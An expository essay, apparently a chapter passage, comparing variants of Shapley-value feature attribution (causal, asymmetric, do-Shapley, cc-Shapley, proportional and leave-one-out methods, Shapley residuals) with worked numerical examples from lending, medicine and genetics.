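Kumar and colleagues object that the explanation now depends on prior causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues answer that users can supply as much or as little as they have, and that with none the method returns ordinary Shapley values. They advise having a domain expert verify the causal claims, and see this responsibility as a consequence of the method's flexibility rather than a flaw. That's reasonable when the causal order is obvious, as with age and education. But in the test case, reversing one arrow moves all the credit from x1 to x2, and we couldn't determine the arrow's direction from any amount of data on two identical columns.

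Assuming that one input causally precedes another can change their shares of the credit, even if the first has no effect on the second. *Causal Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs, x1 and x2, is 1. Knowing only one input doesn't help predict the output, so whichever input is added second gets all the credit. When the output is 1, ordinary Shapley values give each input 1/4. If we declare that x1 precedes x2 in the causal order, the shares become 0 for x1 and 1/2 for x2.

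Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that a cause can never get credit for its interactions with its effects if it always joins first.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, offer a softer version. Besides ruling out some orders, the user can give each variable a weight that makes it more likely to join late. If x2 has r times the weight of x1 in the test case and we rule out neither order, its share is

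1 / (2(1 + r)).

The share of x2 is 1/4 when the weights are equal and 1/8 when r is 3. Lee and colleagues suggest varying one weight while holding the others fixed, to see how much the result depends on it. Here the share can be anything between 0 and 1/2, depending only on the weights.

### Intervening on the applicant instead of the form

Janzing and colleagues treat an intervention as typing a new value into the form, which leaves the other fields alone. *Causal Shapley Values* instead considers interventions in the world. If education affects income, giving someone a degree would change her income too, and the model would receive both new values. The value function is

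v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] − E[ f(X) ],

where "do" now means setting the real variables and letting the consequences follow. All orders count equally, so symmetry returns.

In the test case, setting x1 to 1 always raises the output to 1. Setting x2 to 1 raises the output only if x2 causes x1. This gives different shares from the asymmetric method:

| How the copies are related | Asymmetric shares of x1, x2 | Causal shares of x1, x2 |
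|---|---|---|
| x1 causes x2 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| x2 causes x1 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Common cause | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |

An unused variable now gets credit only if it affects something the model uses. The last row shows the advantage over asymmetric values, which still rely on conditional averages and so credit x2 merely for being correlated.

The method also splits each marginal contribution into the direct effect of entering a value and the indirect effect through other variables, as noted earlier. When variable i joins a coalition S, its direct effect is

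E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(x_S) ] − E[ f(X) | do(x_S) ],

and its indirect effect is

E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(x_S, x_i) ] − E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(x_S) ].

An unused variable has no direct effect, so any credit it gets is indirect.

The earlier applicant has a high income and a low postcode index. Her score is 20 points above average, and her conditional shares were −6 for postcode and 26 for income. If the whole correlation of 0.6 between the two variables exists because living in a better area raises income, setting the postcode index to her low value would change the expected score by −12. Postcode's causal share is half of that, −6, all of it indirect, and income's is 26. If the correlation exists instead because richer people choose better areas, postcode gets 0 and income gets 20.

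The conditional shares don't depend on the causal story, so they match the causal ones only if postcode affects income (or each affects the other). Asymmetric values with postcode first give −12 and 32. *Causal Shapley Values* cites psychological theories in which people weigh several possible scenarios, which favors averaging over orders, and others in which people mostly blame the root cause when events form a chain in time. It doesn't claim that one of these splits is always better.

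One example compares bicycle rentals in Washington on two days in 2012, one in October and one in December. Both days were about 13 °C, and a boosted-tree model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature, even though 13 °C is cold for early October and warm for December. Asymmetric values give most of the credit to the season, and causal values divide it between season and temperature.

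Instead of drawing a complete causal diagram, users can put the variables into groups, order the groups, and state whether the variables in each group share a common cause or affect each other. In the bicycle example, the order was the long-term trend, then the season, then the weather. The method then estimates the required distributions from data with the tools for conditional values. In this example, it assumed that the variables were jointly normal.

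Causal values don't avoid impossible inputs. The earlier model, 11x1 − 10x2, makes the same predictions as x1 on all real data. If x1 causes its copy x2, setting x2 to 1 leaves x1 equally likely to be 0 or 1, so we have to run the model on (0, 1), where it outputs −10. The causal shares are 3 and −2.5, which are smaller in magnitude than the interventional shares of 5.5 and −5 but still depend on an output that no real case produces.

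Sun and colleagues object to this kind of intervention because it sets an effect while ignoring its cause. Their method, DAG-SHAP, treats the arrows of the causal diagram as the players instead of the variables. It is meant to credit each variable only for what its causes don't already determine, including any effects it passes on. An exact copy contributes nothing of its own, so if x2 causes x1 in the test case, x2 should get the full 1/2, as with asymmetric values.

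### Explaining the outcome as well as the model

A company may want to know why an employee earns a certain salary, and not only why a model predicted it. Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, can address either question. They define a coalition's worth as the average of a target Y after we set the coalition's variables:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ].

If Y is a model's output, these are causal Shapley values again. If Y is the real salary, there may be no model to explain. In both cases, a variable that doesn't cause Y, directly or through other variables, gets zero.

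*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses the salary example to criticize conditional values. Learning that someone has a degree changes what we expect her age to be, so a conditional value can credit the degree with a difference in age, even though earning a degree has no effect on age.

Earlier versions of the method needed a separate formula for each coalition, and often several fitted models to evaluate it. Parafita and colleagues instead train one simulation of the whole causal system and intervene in it as often as needed. They tested this on 30 synthetic datasets with known answers. Simulations that fitted the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and a simple linear one did worst. All of them had the correct causal diagram, so the test doesn't show how much errors in the diagram would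 matter, though Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to them.

They also found a way to skip unnecessary coalitions. If A affects Y only through B, then A adds nothing once we have set B, so the coalition of A and B has the same worth as B alone. In tests on random diagrams, this made the calculation about ten times faster than evaluating every coalition from scratch. With 100 variables and 1,000 sampled orders, the time fell only from 26 minutes to 21. The method saves no time when every variable affects the target directly, as happens when a model uses every variable on the list.

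The method requires every combination of values to have some chance of occurring, which excludes the test case. The requirement is understandable when Y is a real outcome. If nobody has ever had x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the data contain no information about what such a person would earn.

An individual's outcome can also differ from the average for people with the same characteristics. If people with an employee's characteristics earn $60,000 on average and she earns $63,000, the variables can't account for the remaining $3,000. Parafita and colleagues show that this amount can go to a "noise" player without changing the other shares, as long as the noise is simply added to the salary and no hidden cause affects both the salary and the other variables.

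### Variables that only correct a measurement

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, point out a different problem, in which a variable gets credit that seems to have the wrong sign. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to find out whether she has diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Suppose that

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise,

where C is the grams of carbohydrate she ate and Y is 1 if she has diabetes and 0 otherwise. In this simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10.

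Breakfast has no relation to diabetes. But if a patient with high glucose ate a large breakfast, the breakfast may explain the reading, and diabetes becomes less likely. Statisticians call glucose (G) a collider because breakfast (C) and diabetes (Y) both affect it. Once we know a collider's value, its causes become related even if they were independent before.

For a patient with G = 135 and C = 100, knowing only her glucose raises the estimated chance of diabetes from 15% to 37%, while knowing only her breakfast carbohydrates leaves it at 15%. Knowing both lowers it to 0.3%. Ordinary conditional Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates −18.3 percentage points and glucose +3.6. A careless reader could conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

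Martin and Haufe's remedy is to observe the variable whose importance we want but intervene on the others:

φ(i) = the sum, over all S without i, of the usual weight × ( E[ Y | x_i, do(x_S) ] − E[ Y | do(x_S) ] ).

Setting G by hand cuts its link to both of its causes, so it no longer makes breakfast informative about diabetes. The share of C is then zero. The methods described so far give very different answers for this patient (in percentage points):

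| Method | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley values | −18.3 | +3.6 | −14.7 |
| Causal Shapley values for the best model | −27.9 | +13.2 | −14.7 |
| Asymmetric values, carbohydrates first | 0 | −14.7 | −14.7 |
| do-Shapley values for the disease itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley values | 0 | +3.6 | +3.6 |

Do-Shapley values are zero in the example because neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes. Causal Shapley values don't help because a model's inputs always cause its output, and a good model lowers its estimate when C is high.

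The cc-Shapley values no longer add up to the prediction minus the average, which Martin and Haufe accept. This is a serious drawback when explaining a prediction. The patient's estimated risk is far below average, but the only nonzero number in her explanation is positive. A doctor who asked why the estimate was so low would need to know about the breakfast. The negative share for carbohydrates correctly describes how the estimate changes, and is wrong only if read as a claim about what carbohydrates do to people.

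An unused variable can still get credit. If Y equals x1, and x1 causes its copy x2, the cc-Shapley values at (1, 1) are 1/2 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. These add up to 3/4, which is more than the 1/2 there is to divide.

Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight input variables each. They compared one variable's importance before and after taking a second variable into account. When the second variable was a collider, observing it often changed the first variable's importance a lot, while intervening on it made almost no difference. They used an algorithm to infer the causal diagrams from the data, which is possible for linear systems whose noise isn't normally distributed.

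In a second simulation of diabetes, a high body mass index raised the risk, but its ordinary Shapley values were negative. Its cc-Shapley values were positive.

They also analyzed real measurements of eight proteins, trying to predict the level of one, PKA. The ordinary Shapley values for two of the others, PKC and P38, differed from each protein's individual relation to PKA, and the cc-Shapley values were closer to it. The comparison shows that the method behaves as designed, but not that its shares are right, because nobody knows the correct shares for these data.

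The method requires the full causal diagram and assumes there are no hidden common causes. It also requires fitting two models for each variable in each context, so the amount of computation grows quickly.

### Staying near the data

Other repairs need no causal knowledge and try only to avoid unrealistic inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) proposes one, which Frye and colleagues use as the basis for asymmetric values. The data manifold is the region where real cases lie. As an example of unrealistic inputs, the paper replaces some pixels in an image of one handwritten digit with pixels from another, which produces pictures that don't look like any digit. It estimates conditional values with generative and regression methods of the kind described earlier, so an unused variable gets the same credit as under any other conditional method, which is 1/4 in the test case.

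ManifoldShap, from Taufiq and colleagues, can give very different values depending on where the user draws the boundary of the allowed region. Suppose x1 and x2 disagree in one row out of 10,000. A region that covers 99.9% of the data can leave out the mismatched inputs, and each variable then gets 1/4. If the region includes them, x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0. The only intermediate step is to include just one of the two mismatched inputs.

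Cohort Shapley, from Mase, Owen and Seiler, averages only over real cases, so an auditor could use it with a file of past applicants and their scores, without access to the model. The auditor must decide how similar two people have to be to count as a match. An unused variable can still get credit, and in the test case it again gets 1/4.

### Dividing in proportion

The remaining repair keeps the conditional averages and changes Shapley's rule. It comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty about a model's inputs affects its output. Instead of dividing a single prediction among the variables, researchers divide the variance of the output over a whole dataset. They call the shares given by Shapley's rule "Shapley effects", and the credit that unused variables receive "Shapley's joke". For example, if the output is x1, and x2 is a normal variable with correlation ρ to x1,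 then x2 gets ρ²/2 of the variance.

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) makes two changes. The first is to measure what we lose by not knowing a group of variables A. Let w(A) be the fraction of the output's variance that remains, on average, when we know every variable outside A. An unused variable has w = 0, because the other variables already determine the output.

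Shapley values would be the same for w as for the usual game, so this change alone has no effect. The second change is to weight each order in proportion to

1 / ( w(first player) × w(first two players) × … × w(all players) ).

An order gets a large weight if the players who join early have small losses. If an unused variable joins first, the formula divides by zero, and an extension of the rule covers this case. Roughly speaking, such orders take all the weight, and in them the unused variable adds nothing. For two variables, the result is simple:

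φ(1) = w(1) / ( w(1) + w(2) ) × w(both).

If the output is x1 and the correlation is ρ, then w(1) = 1 − ρ² and w(2) = 0. So x1 gets all of the importance and x2 gets none, even at a correlation of 0.99. More generally, Herin and colleagues prove that if no variable is a deterministic function of the others, every variable that isn't needed to compute the output gets zero and every other variable gets a positive share.

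The rule also changes the shares of variables that the model does use. Suppose the output is x1 + 3x2 + x3. Each variable has variance 1, and the only correlation is 0.9, between x2 and x3. The variance of the output is 16.4.

| Variable | Shapley effect | Proportional marginal effect |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x2 | 8.46 | 13.86 |
| x3 | 6.94 | 1.54 |

Shapley effects give x2 and x3 almost equal importance because either one can be mostly predicted from the other. The proportional rule divides their joint contribution in a ratio of 9 to 1, the ratio of their squared coefficients.

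Shapley values and the proportional rule can give different shares even when the variables are independent. For f = 2a + 4b + 4ab, Shapley values divide the variance of 36 into 12 for a and 24 for b, while the proportional rule gives about 13.8 and 22.2. Each variable's loss includes the full variance of the interaction, so the losses, 20 and 32, add up to 16 more than the total variance. Shapley values subtract half of this excess from each loss, while the proportional rule subtracts more from the larger loss, which breaks additivity.

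Unlike interventional values, proportional marginal effects don't depend on outputs for impossible inputs, because they use only variances within the data. They can therefore satisfy all three requirements, but only on data where the requirements don't conflict. With exact copies, the assumption about deterministic functions fails, and the formula gives each copy half, whether or not the model uses it. The assumption also fails when a categorical variable is split into several columns, or when an extra column is the product of two others.

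Nearly identical variables remain a problem for anyone who retrains models. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.999, the models f(x) = x1 and f(x) = x2 make almost the same predictions, but x1 gets all the credit in the first model and x2 gets all of it in the second.

Herin and colleagues recommend reporting proportional marginal effects alongside Shapley effects. Suppose the output is x1 + x2, with x1 and x2 independent, and an unused x3 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. The Shapley effects of x1, x2 and x3 are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16, and their proportional marginal effects are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Together, the two measures indicate that the model doesn't need x3 but that x3 still carries information about the output.

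The rule can't directly explain why the loan applicant's score is 60 points below average, because it requires a game in which a coalition's worth is never negative and never falls when a variable is added. The variance game meets this condition, but in the game for a single prediction, learning another variable's value can lower the expected score.

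## Choosing the value function by the question asked

Conditional and interventional Shapley values can differ sharply for the same prediction, and none of the repairs removes the need to choose between them. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee argue that this isn't a flaw, because the two versions answer different questions. Interventional values are for people who want to understand a particular model, while conditional values are for people who care more about the patterns in the data than about the model. On their view, knowing what the explanation is for resolves the dilemma.

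This reply is good but limited. The experiments supporting it prove less than they seem to, and people ask more than two questions about importance.

### Three studies of linear models

Chen and his co-authors used US health survey data on 25,535 people to study a linear model that predicts who will die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional value of body mass index was therefore zero. Conditional values for the four variables in the model were similar to the interventional ones. When the researchers added body mass index as a fifth player, its conditional value rose above zero and the other variables lost some importance, although the model hadn't changed. The researchers think this could help expose a model that relies on a sensitive variable through proxies, but they concede that ordinary correlation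 analysis can find proxies too.

The researchers then studied loans from LendingClub, a website where people lend to each other. They used a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the variables by their Shapley values and reset up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time from the top. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

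The last study looked for genes that affect a drug's success. The researchers used real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, picked 40 of the genes at random, and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. At every cutoff, the top of the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 genes than the top of the interventional one. Both rankings did better than a random ordering.

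### A comparison with only one possible winner

The loan result was certain before the study, because in a linear model a variable's interventional value is exactly how far the log odds fall when we reset the variable to its average. Resetting variables in order of their interventional values therefore removes the largest contributions first, and no other order can lower the log odds faster. The researchers give much the same explanation, but they treat the result as support for interventional values rather than as a limit of the test.

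Suppose a model's predicted log odds of default rise by 1 for each standard deviation of debt above average, and the model ignores the number of credit cards, which has a correlation of 0.8 with debt. An applicant is one standard deviation above average in debt and two above in cards. If both variables are normally distributed, her conditional values are 0.8 for cards and 0.2 for debt. If she used these values to decide what to change, she would first set cards to the average, which would leave her prediction the same. Her interventional values are 0 for cards and 1 for debt, so she would instead set debt to the average, which would bring her predicted log odds down to the average. Conditional values are therefore a poor guide to which input to change, but they may still be useful for other questions.

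A model with interactions would have made a fairer test. In the earlier model f = 2a + 4b + 4ab, resetting a from 1 to its average of 0 lowers the prediction at (1, 1) by 6, from 10 to 4, although a's interventional share is 4.

The rejected applicants the researchers have in mind also face a harder question than the one in the study. An applicant can't change her age, and paying off a loan may change several entries on the form at once. To decide what to do, she would need to know how her circumstances affect each other as well as how the model uses them.

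### Correlated genes and real causes

The gene study is more informative because nothing guaranteed its result. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the one it keeps may not be the cause. Suppose genes A and B have a correlation of 0.9, only A affects the response, and the lasso keeps only B. A's interventional values are zero, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. With conditional values, A's average size is about 72% of B's, which puts it just below B.

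If the lasso had correctly kept A, though, B would have got the 72%. Conditional values can't show which of the two genes is the cause. They help a biologist drawing up a list of genes to test, because both genes end up on it.

The researchers also replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that tends to divide the weight among correlated variables instead of choosing one. Interventional values for the elastic net found more of the 40 genes than interventional values for the lasso, and did about as well as conditional values for the lasso. The improvement therefore came from spreading the credit among correlated variables, which either the model or the explanation can do. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

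The label "true to the data" is slightly misleading, because conditional values still divide the *model's* prediction. They do not reflect patterns in the data that the model has not learned.

Finding causes is a further question again. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, give an example in which a variable that causes nothing gets the most credit. Three independent variables A, B and C cause the target T, which is their sum plus noise. They also cause S, which is their sum plus separate noise of the same size. S neither affects T nor results from it. As in Lipovetsky and Conklin's game, the value of a coalition is R²:

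| Variables known | Variance of T explained |
|---|---|
| One cause | 1/4 |
| S | 9/16 |
| Two causes | 1/2 |
| One cause and S | 7/12 |
| Two causes and S | 5/8 |
| All three causes, with or without S | 3/4 |

S is equally likely to join first, second, third or last, and adds 9/16, 1/3, 1/8 or 0 respectively. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.255. Each of the real causes has a Shapley value of only 0.165.

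S does well because it summarizes all three causes. A gene that several causal genes switch on could also summarize them, and would then outrank them. The simulated drug response shows that conditional values can help find causes when the model omits some of them, but this doesn't make conditional values a method of causal discovery. The variants that use causal knowledge need someone to supply it first.

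### Four meanings of "irrelevant"

If "the model or the data" is too coarse, what should replace it? Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, start from the opposite end and ask what it would mean for a variable *not* to matter. They distinguish four meanings:

- Functional: the model doesn't use the variable.
- Statistical: the variable carries no information about the outcome, either by itself or once we know all the others.
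- Predictive: the best model without the variable is as accurate as the best model with it.
- Causal: setting the variable to a different value in the world would not change the outcome.

A variable can be irrelevant in one sense and important in another. In their chain X1 → X2 → X3 → Y, each variable equals the one before it plus independent noise. If X1 and all the noise terms have a variance of 1, Y has a variance of 4. Taken alone, X1 explains 1 of that 4, X2 explains 2 and X3 explains 3. Once we know X3, the other two add no information about Y.

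X1 therefore adds 1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins later. It joins first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The same calculation gives 5/6 to X2 and 11/6 to X3.

| Variable | Shapley value | Explained variance lost without it | Change in Y if we raise it by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| X2 | 5/6 | 0 | 1 |
| X3 | 11/6 | 1 | 1 |

Whether 1/3 is the right value for X1 depends on the question. Someone deciding which variables to measure would find it too high, because X1 is useless to anyone who has X3. Someone looking for a way to change Y would find it too low, because raising X1 by 1 changes Y as much as raising X3 by 1 does. The Shapley value instead measures how much X1 helps to predict Y on average over all the sets of variables we might already know. This average is reasonable to calculate, but people rarely want to know it.

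Interactions separate the two statistical meanings. Toss two fair coins and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them lands heads. Either coin by itself carries no information about Y, but each is essential once we know the other. (One of the paper's printed examples of this doesn't work, because it sets Y equal to X1, so nothing is left to learn about Y once X1 is known.)

Whether a variable is irrelevant to prediction also depends on the models we allow. Let X1 be uniform between −1 and 1, and let both X2 and Y equal X1². X1 determines X2, so a flexible model can predict Y without X2. But a linear model without X2 can do no better than predict the mean of Y, because the best straight line through Y against X1 is flat.

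Fairness criteria differ in the same way. Demographic parity requires the score to be statistically independent of race. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true outcome, such as those who went on to repay. Counterfactual fairness is a causal criterion, which requires that changing someone's race, with everything that follows from it, would not change the score. In the redlining example, race is functionally irrelevant, yet the lender may still fail all three tests. Once an auditor decides which test applies, they can often check it directly from the scores, without dividing the scores among the variables.

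### Using Shapley values to choose variables

People often use Shapley values to choose the variables for a smaller model. They keep the variables with the highest values, or repeatedly drop the one with the lowest and recompute. Ma and Tourani show that both methods can fail.

In their example with S, the top three variables are S and two of the causes, which together explain 5/8 of the variance. The three causes together would explain 3/4. Dropping the lowest-ranked variable first also removes a cause and keeps S.

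Ma and Tourani give a more extreme example in which C affects T only through A and B. The best classifier using only C is right about 82% of the time, compared with 52.5% for A or B alone. A and B together reach 90%, and adding C doesn't help. But the Shapley values are about 0.22 for C and 0.09 each for A and B, so C gets more credit than A and B combined, even though it isn't needed. Ma and Tourani built these examples to prove that such failures are possible, and don't say how often they happen in real data.

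Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, take as an axiom that a variable's importance should be zero if and only if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. Conditional Shapley importance violates this axiom because it gives credit to irrelevant variables that are correlated with relevant ones.

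In theory, interventional Shapley importance gives zero to a variable that adds no information, because the best possible model doesn't use such a variable and interventional values give zero to whatever the model doesn't use. This assumes that no variable is an exact function of the others, which rules out copies, and that the fitted model is close to the best possible one. Hooker and Mentch's forests, trained on small and highly correlated samples, didn't meet the second assumption. The main simulation by Reyero Lobo and colleagues was easier, with 5,000 rows and correlations of 0.6 or less. There, only the conditional Shapley measure and its close relatives gave importance to an irrelevant variable. The researchers also tested stronger correlations and believe the assumption usually holds, but this is less certain for small, highly correlated datasets.

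Another method, MinShap, keeps the Shapley game but scores each variable by its *smallest* marginal contribution to any coalition instead of the average. On the chain it gives 0, 0 and 1, as we want for choosing variables. With the two coins it gives zero to both, because neither helps by itself. Raskutti and colleagues include MinShap in their comparison, and when they applied it to 461 tumor samples with 300 closely related biological measurements, all 300 got zero.

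### Leaving one variable out

The main rival to Shapley values for this purpose is much simpler:

leave-one-out importance of i = v(all variables) − v(all variables except i).

The amount that i adds when it joins last is one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages. In Ma and Tourani's first example, this amount is 1/8 for each cause and 0 for S, so using it to decide what to drop gives the right answer. It satisfies the axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues under the same kind of assumptions, and computing it takes one comparison per variable instead of one per coalition.

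There are several ways to compute it, often under different names. One is to retrain the model without the variable and measure how much the squared error rises. Another is to keep the model, replace the variable with a random draw from its distribution given the other variables, and take half the rise in squared error. For X3 in the chain, the replacement raises the squared error by 2, which gives the 1 in the table. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that researchers have treated such methods as incomparable although they estimate the same number.

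Leave-one-out importance gives two identical columns a score of zero each, because removing either one loses no information. Someone who then deletes both loses the information they shared. The safe procedure is to remove one variable and recompute the scores before considering the next.

Near-copies cause a milder version of the problem. In a linear model with two standardized variables, the leave-one-out importance of a variable is its squared coefficient times (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two. At ρ = 0.9, a variable with a coefficient of 1 scores 0.19. In simulations by Raskutti and colleagues, the model included three pairs of nearly identical variables and twelve columns of pure noise. The leave-one-out scores of the useful variables were so low that estimation error made them indistinguishable from those of the noise columns.

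Verdinelli and Wasserman call this "correlation distortion". They would divide the score by the part of the variable's variance that the other variables don't explain, which restores the score to 1 in this example. When variables are near-copies, this means dividing one tiny estimate by another. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the low score is sometimes what we want. In a model of house prices, floor area and number of rooms carry much of the same information, so it makes sense to discount both when we want to know what each adds, but not when we have to rely on only one of them.

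*True to the Model or True to the Data?* suggests avoiding correlation by rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which conditional and interventional values agree. In 2025, Du, Roeder and Wasserman similarly computed importance for transformed, independent variables and then translated it back to the original ones. According to Reyero Lobo and colleagues, the translation can again give importance to irrelevant variables.

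### From the question to the method

Sometimes the choice makes no practical difference. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) describes a fairness audit in which a second model, the "inspector", is trained to predict people's ethnic group from the attributions of the original model's predictions. If it succeeds, the original model is treating the groups differently. The researchers compared interventional and conditional values on four prediction tasks with US census data, using linear models. On the income task, the inspector scored 0.736438 with one and 0.736439 with the other, where 0.5 is chance.

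For a linear model, both kinds of attribution are linear functions of the inputs, so a linear inspector can usually extract the same information from either. The match is therefore weak evidence that the two versions agreed on these data. The inspector's coefficients are better evidence, because they could have differed but were almost identical, apart from one reversed sign that looks like a misprint. Both versions are quick to compute for a linear model, and if they agree, there is no need to settle which one is right.

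When they don't agree, the question has to decide:

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How does this model use its inputs? | Interventional Shapley values, with a check for unrealistic inputs |
| What does each variable tell us about the score, proxies included? | Conditional Shapley values, with a stated list of players |
| Which variables can we drop? | Leave-one-out importance, recomputed after each removal |
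| What happens to the score if this entry changes? | Change the entry and run the model again |
| What would change the outcome in the world? | An experiment or a causal model |

Two of the five rows involve Shapley values. That seems about right, since people often use them when a more direct calculation would be enough.

Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional values as the default for tree models on tabular data, and a discussion of conditional values when variables are closely related for structural reasons. This default is sensible for explaining a model but would be bad for an auditor looking for proxies.

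They also propose a ten-item checklist for published attributions: the model and the exact output, the definition and grouping of the variables, the reference data, the value function, the sampling method, the axioms that hold, the number of samples and random seeds, a test that the attributions depend on what the model learned, a measure of accuracy or stability, and the known ways the method can fail. They point out that a "Shapley value" is not well defined unless the value function is stated.

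The list covers the calculation thoroughly but omits what decision the explanation is meant to inform and whether the players include variables the model ignores. Including such variables can change every conditional share. For software such as shap, the report should also include the version and settings.

The bank that scored an applicant 60 points below average could state most of this in a few lines: "These numbers show how our model used the five entries on your form to score you, compared with 1,000 randomly chosen applicants. They are interventional Shapley values of the score. They do not show what would happen if you changed an entry, or whether other facts about you are related to your score."

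## Checking what the average over coalitions hides

Conditional and interventional Shapley values agree when a model's inputs are independent, but they can still mislead. Each value averages a variable's marginal contributions to many coalitions, and very different contributions can have the same average.

### What additivity adds

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all the axioms, but this uniqueness depends on additivity. Kumar and colleagues describe another rule that satisfies the other axioms by giving null players nothing and all other players equal shares. For the model 2a + 4b at (1, 1), where a and b are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1, this rule gives each variable 3. Additivity excludes the rule because a gets 2 from the model 2a and b gets 4 from the model 4b, so they must get 2 and 4 from the sum.

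Kumar and colleagues quote a 1994 textbook in which the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein call additivity "mathematically convenient" but "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and the null-player axiom. The other two each concern a single game, while additivity ties a player's share in one game to her shares in other games, and the sum of two games may not describe anything the players actually do. For example, two partners who merge their shop and café could reasonably divide the profits in a new way, instead of each taking the sum of their old shares.

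For additive models, the axiom is easy to defend. In a linear model with independent variables, a variable adds the same amount to every coalition, namely its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, so averaging over coalitions loses no information.

Products behave differently. Let f = x1 × x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and have mean zero, and suppose we want to explain the output of 1 at (10, 0.1). If we fix only x1 at 10, the average output is 10 × 0 = 0, and fixing only x2 also gives 0. Neither variable adds anything until the other is known, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5. But raising x1 by 0.1 increases the output by only 0.01, while raising x2 by 0.1 doubles it. Kumar and colleagues show that a product of any number of such variables gives them equal shares, whatever their values. They conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative about products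 as the equal-shares rule is about linear models.

That seems a little harsh. Resetting either variable to its average of zero brings the output to zero, so in that sense both are equally responsible for the difference from the average. Symmetry and efficiency alone force the equal shares, so additivity isn't the cause. The result also depends on the averages. If both variables averaged 1 instead of 0, the Shapley values for the same model and input would be 4.95 for x1 and −4.95 for x2, reflecting that 10 is above average and 0.1 is below it.

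### Opposite effects that cancel

Additivity is a bigger problem when a model adds a product to other terms. Let a and b again be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let f = a − 2ab. At (1, 1) the output is −1, and the average output is 0.

| Order of arrival | a adds | b adds |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1 | −2 |
| b, then a | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | −1 |

The share of a is zero, even though flipping a alone moves the output from −1 to 1. Its share was also zero at (1, −1) in the earlier model 2a + 4b + 4ab. The equal-shares rule would give each variable −1/2, so it would not hide a's effect, but few people would accept its answers for linear models.

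*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this kind of cancellation conceals discrimination. A university admits applicants who score above zero on g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for its two departments. A woman who applies to the department where d is 1 scores 0, and the university rejects her. A man who applied to the same department would score 2 and get in. If g and d are independent and average zero, the woman's shares for g and d are both zero.

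The average score is also 0, so there is nothing to divide among the variables, and the explanation contains only zeros even though the decision depended on gender. An auditor could find this dependence by changing the gender on the application and running the model again.

### Measuring what the average leaves out

*Shapley Residuals* proposes a number that users can use to detect such cases. We can picture each coalition as a corner of a cube, or of a square if there are two players. Each edge represents one player joining a coalition, and we label it with that player's marginal contribution.

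To compute the residual of a, we keep the numbers on a's edges and set all the others to zero. We then use least squares to find the game whose marginal contributions are closest to these numbers. In that game, the worth of the full coalition is a's Shapley value. The differences on each edge between these numbers and the game's marginal contributions are a's residual.

For f = a − 2ab at (1, 1), a's edges carry 1 and −1, and b's edges carry zeros. The closest game gives 1/2 to a alone, 1/2 to b alone, and 0 to the two together, so a's Shapley value is 0. A difference of 1/2 or −1/2 remains on each of the four edges. The length of the residual is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is 1. If a added the same amount to every coalition, the fit would be perfect and the residual would be zero.

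With two players, this length is half the gap between a player's two contributions, so an analyst could report the contributions instead. The residual becomes more useful with many variables. With ten, each variable has 512 marginal contributions, too many to read.

Residuals can also show which variables interact. If the variables are independent and average zero, each has a share of 1 at (1, 1, 1) in both x1 + x2 + x3 and x1 + 2x2x3. But raising x2 by 1 adds 1 to the first model's output and 2 to the second's. In the first model, all the residuals are zero. In the second, x2 and x3 each have a nonzero residual, but the residuals of x1 and of x2 and x3 taken together as a group are zero, so x2 and x3 interact with each other but not with x1.

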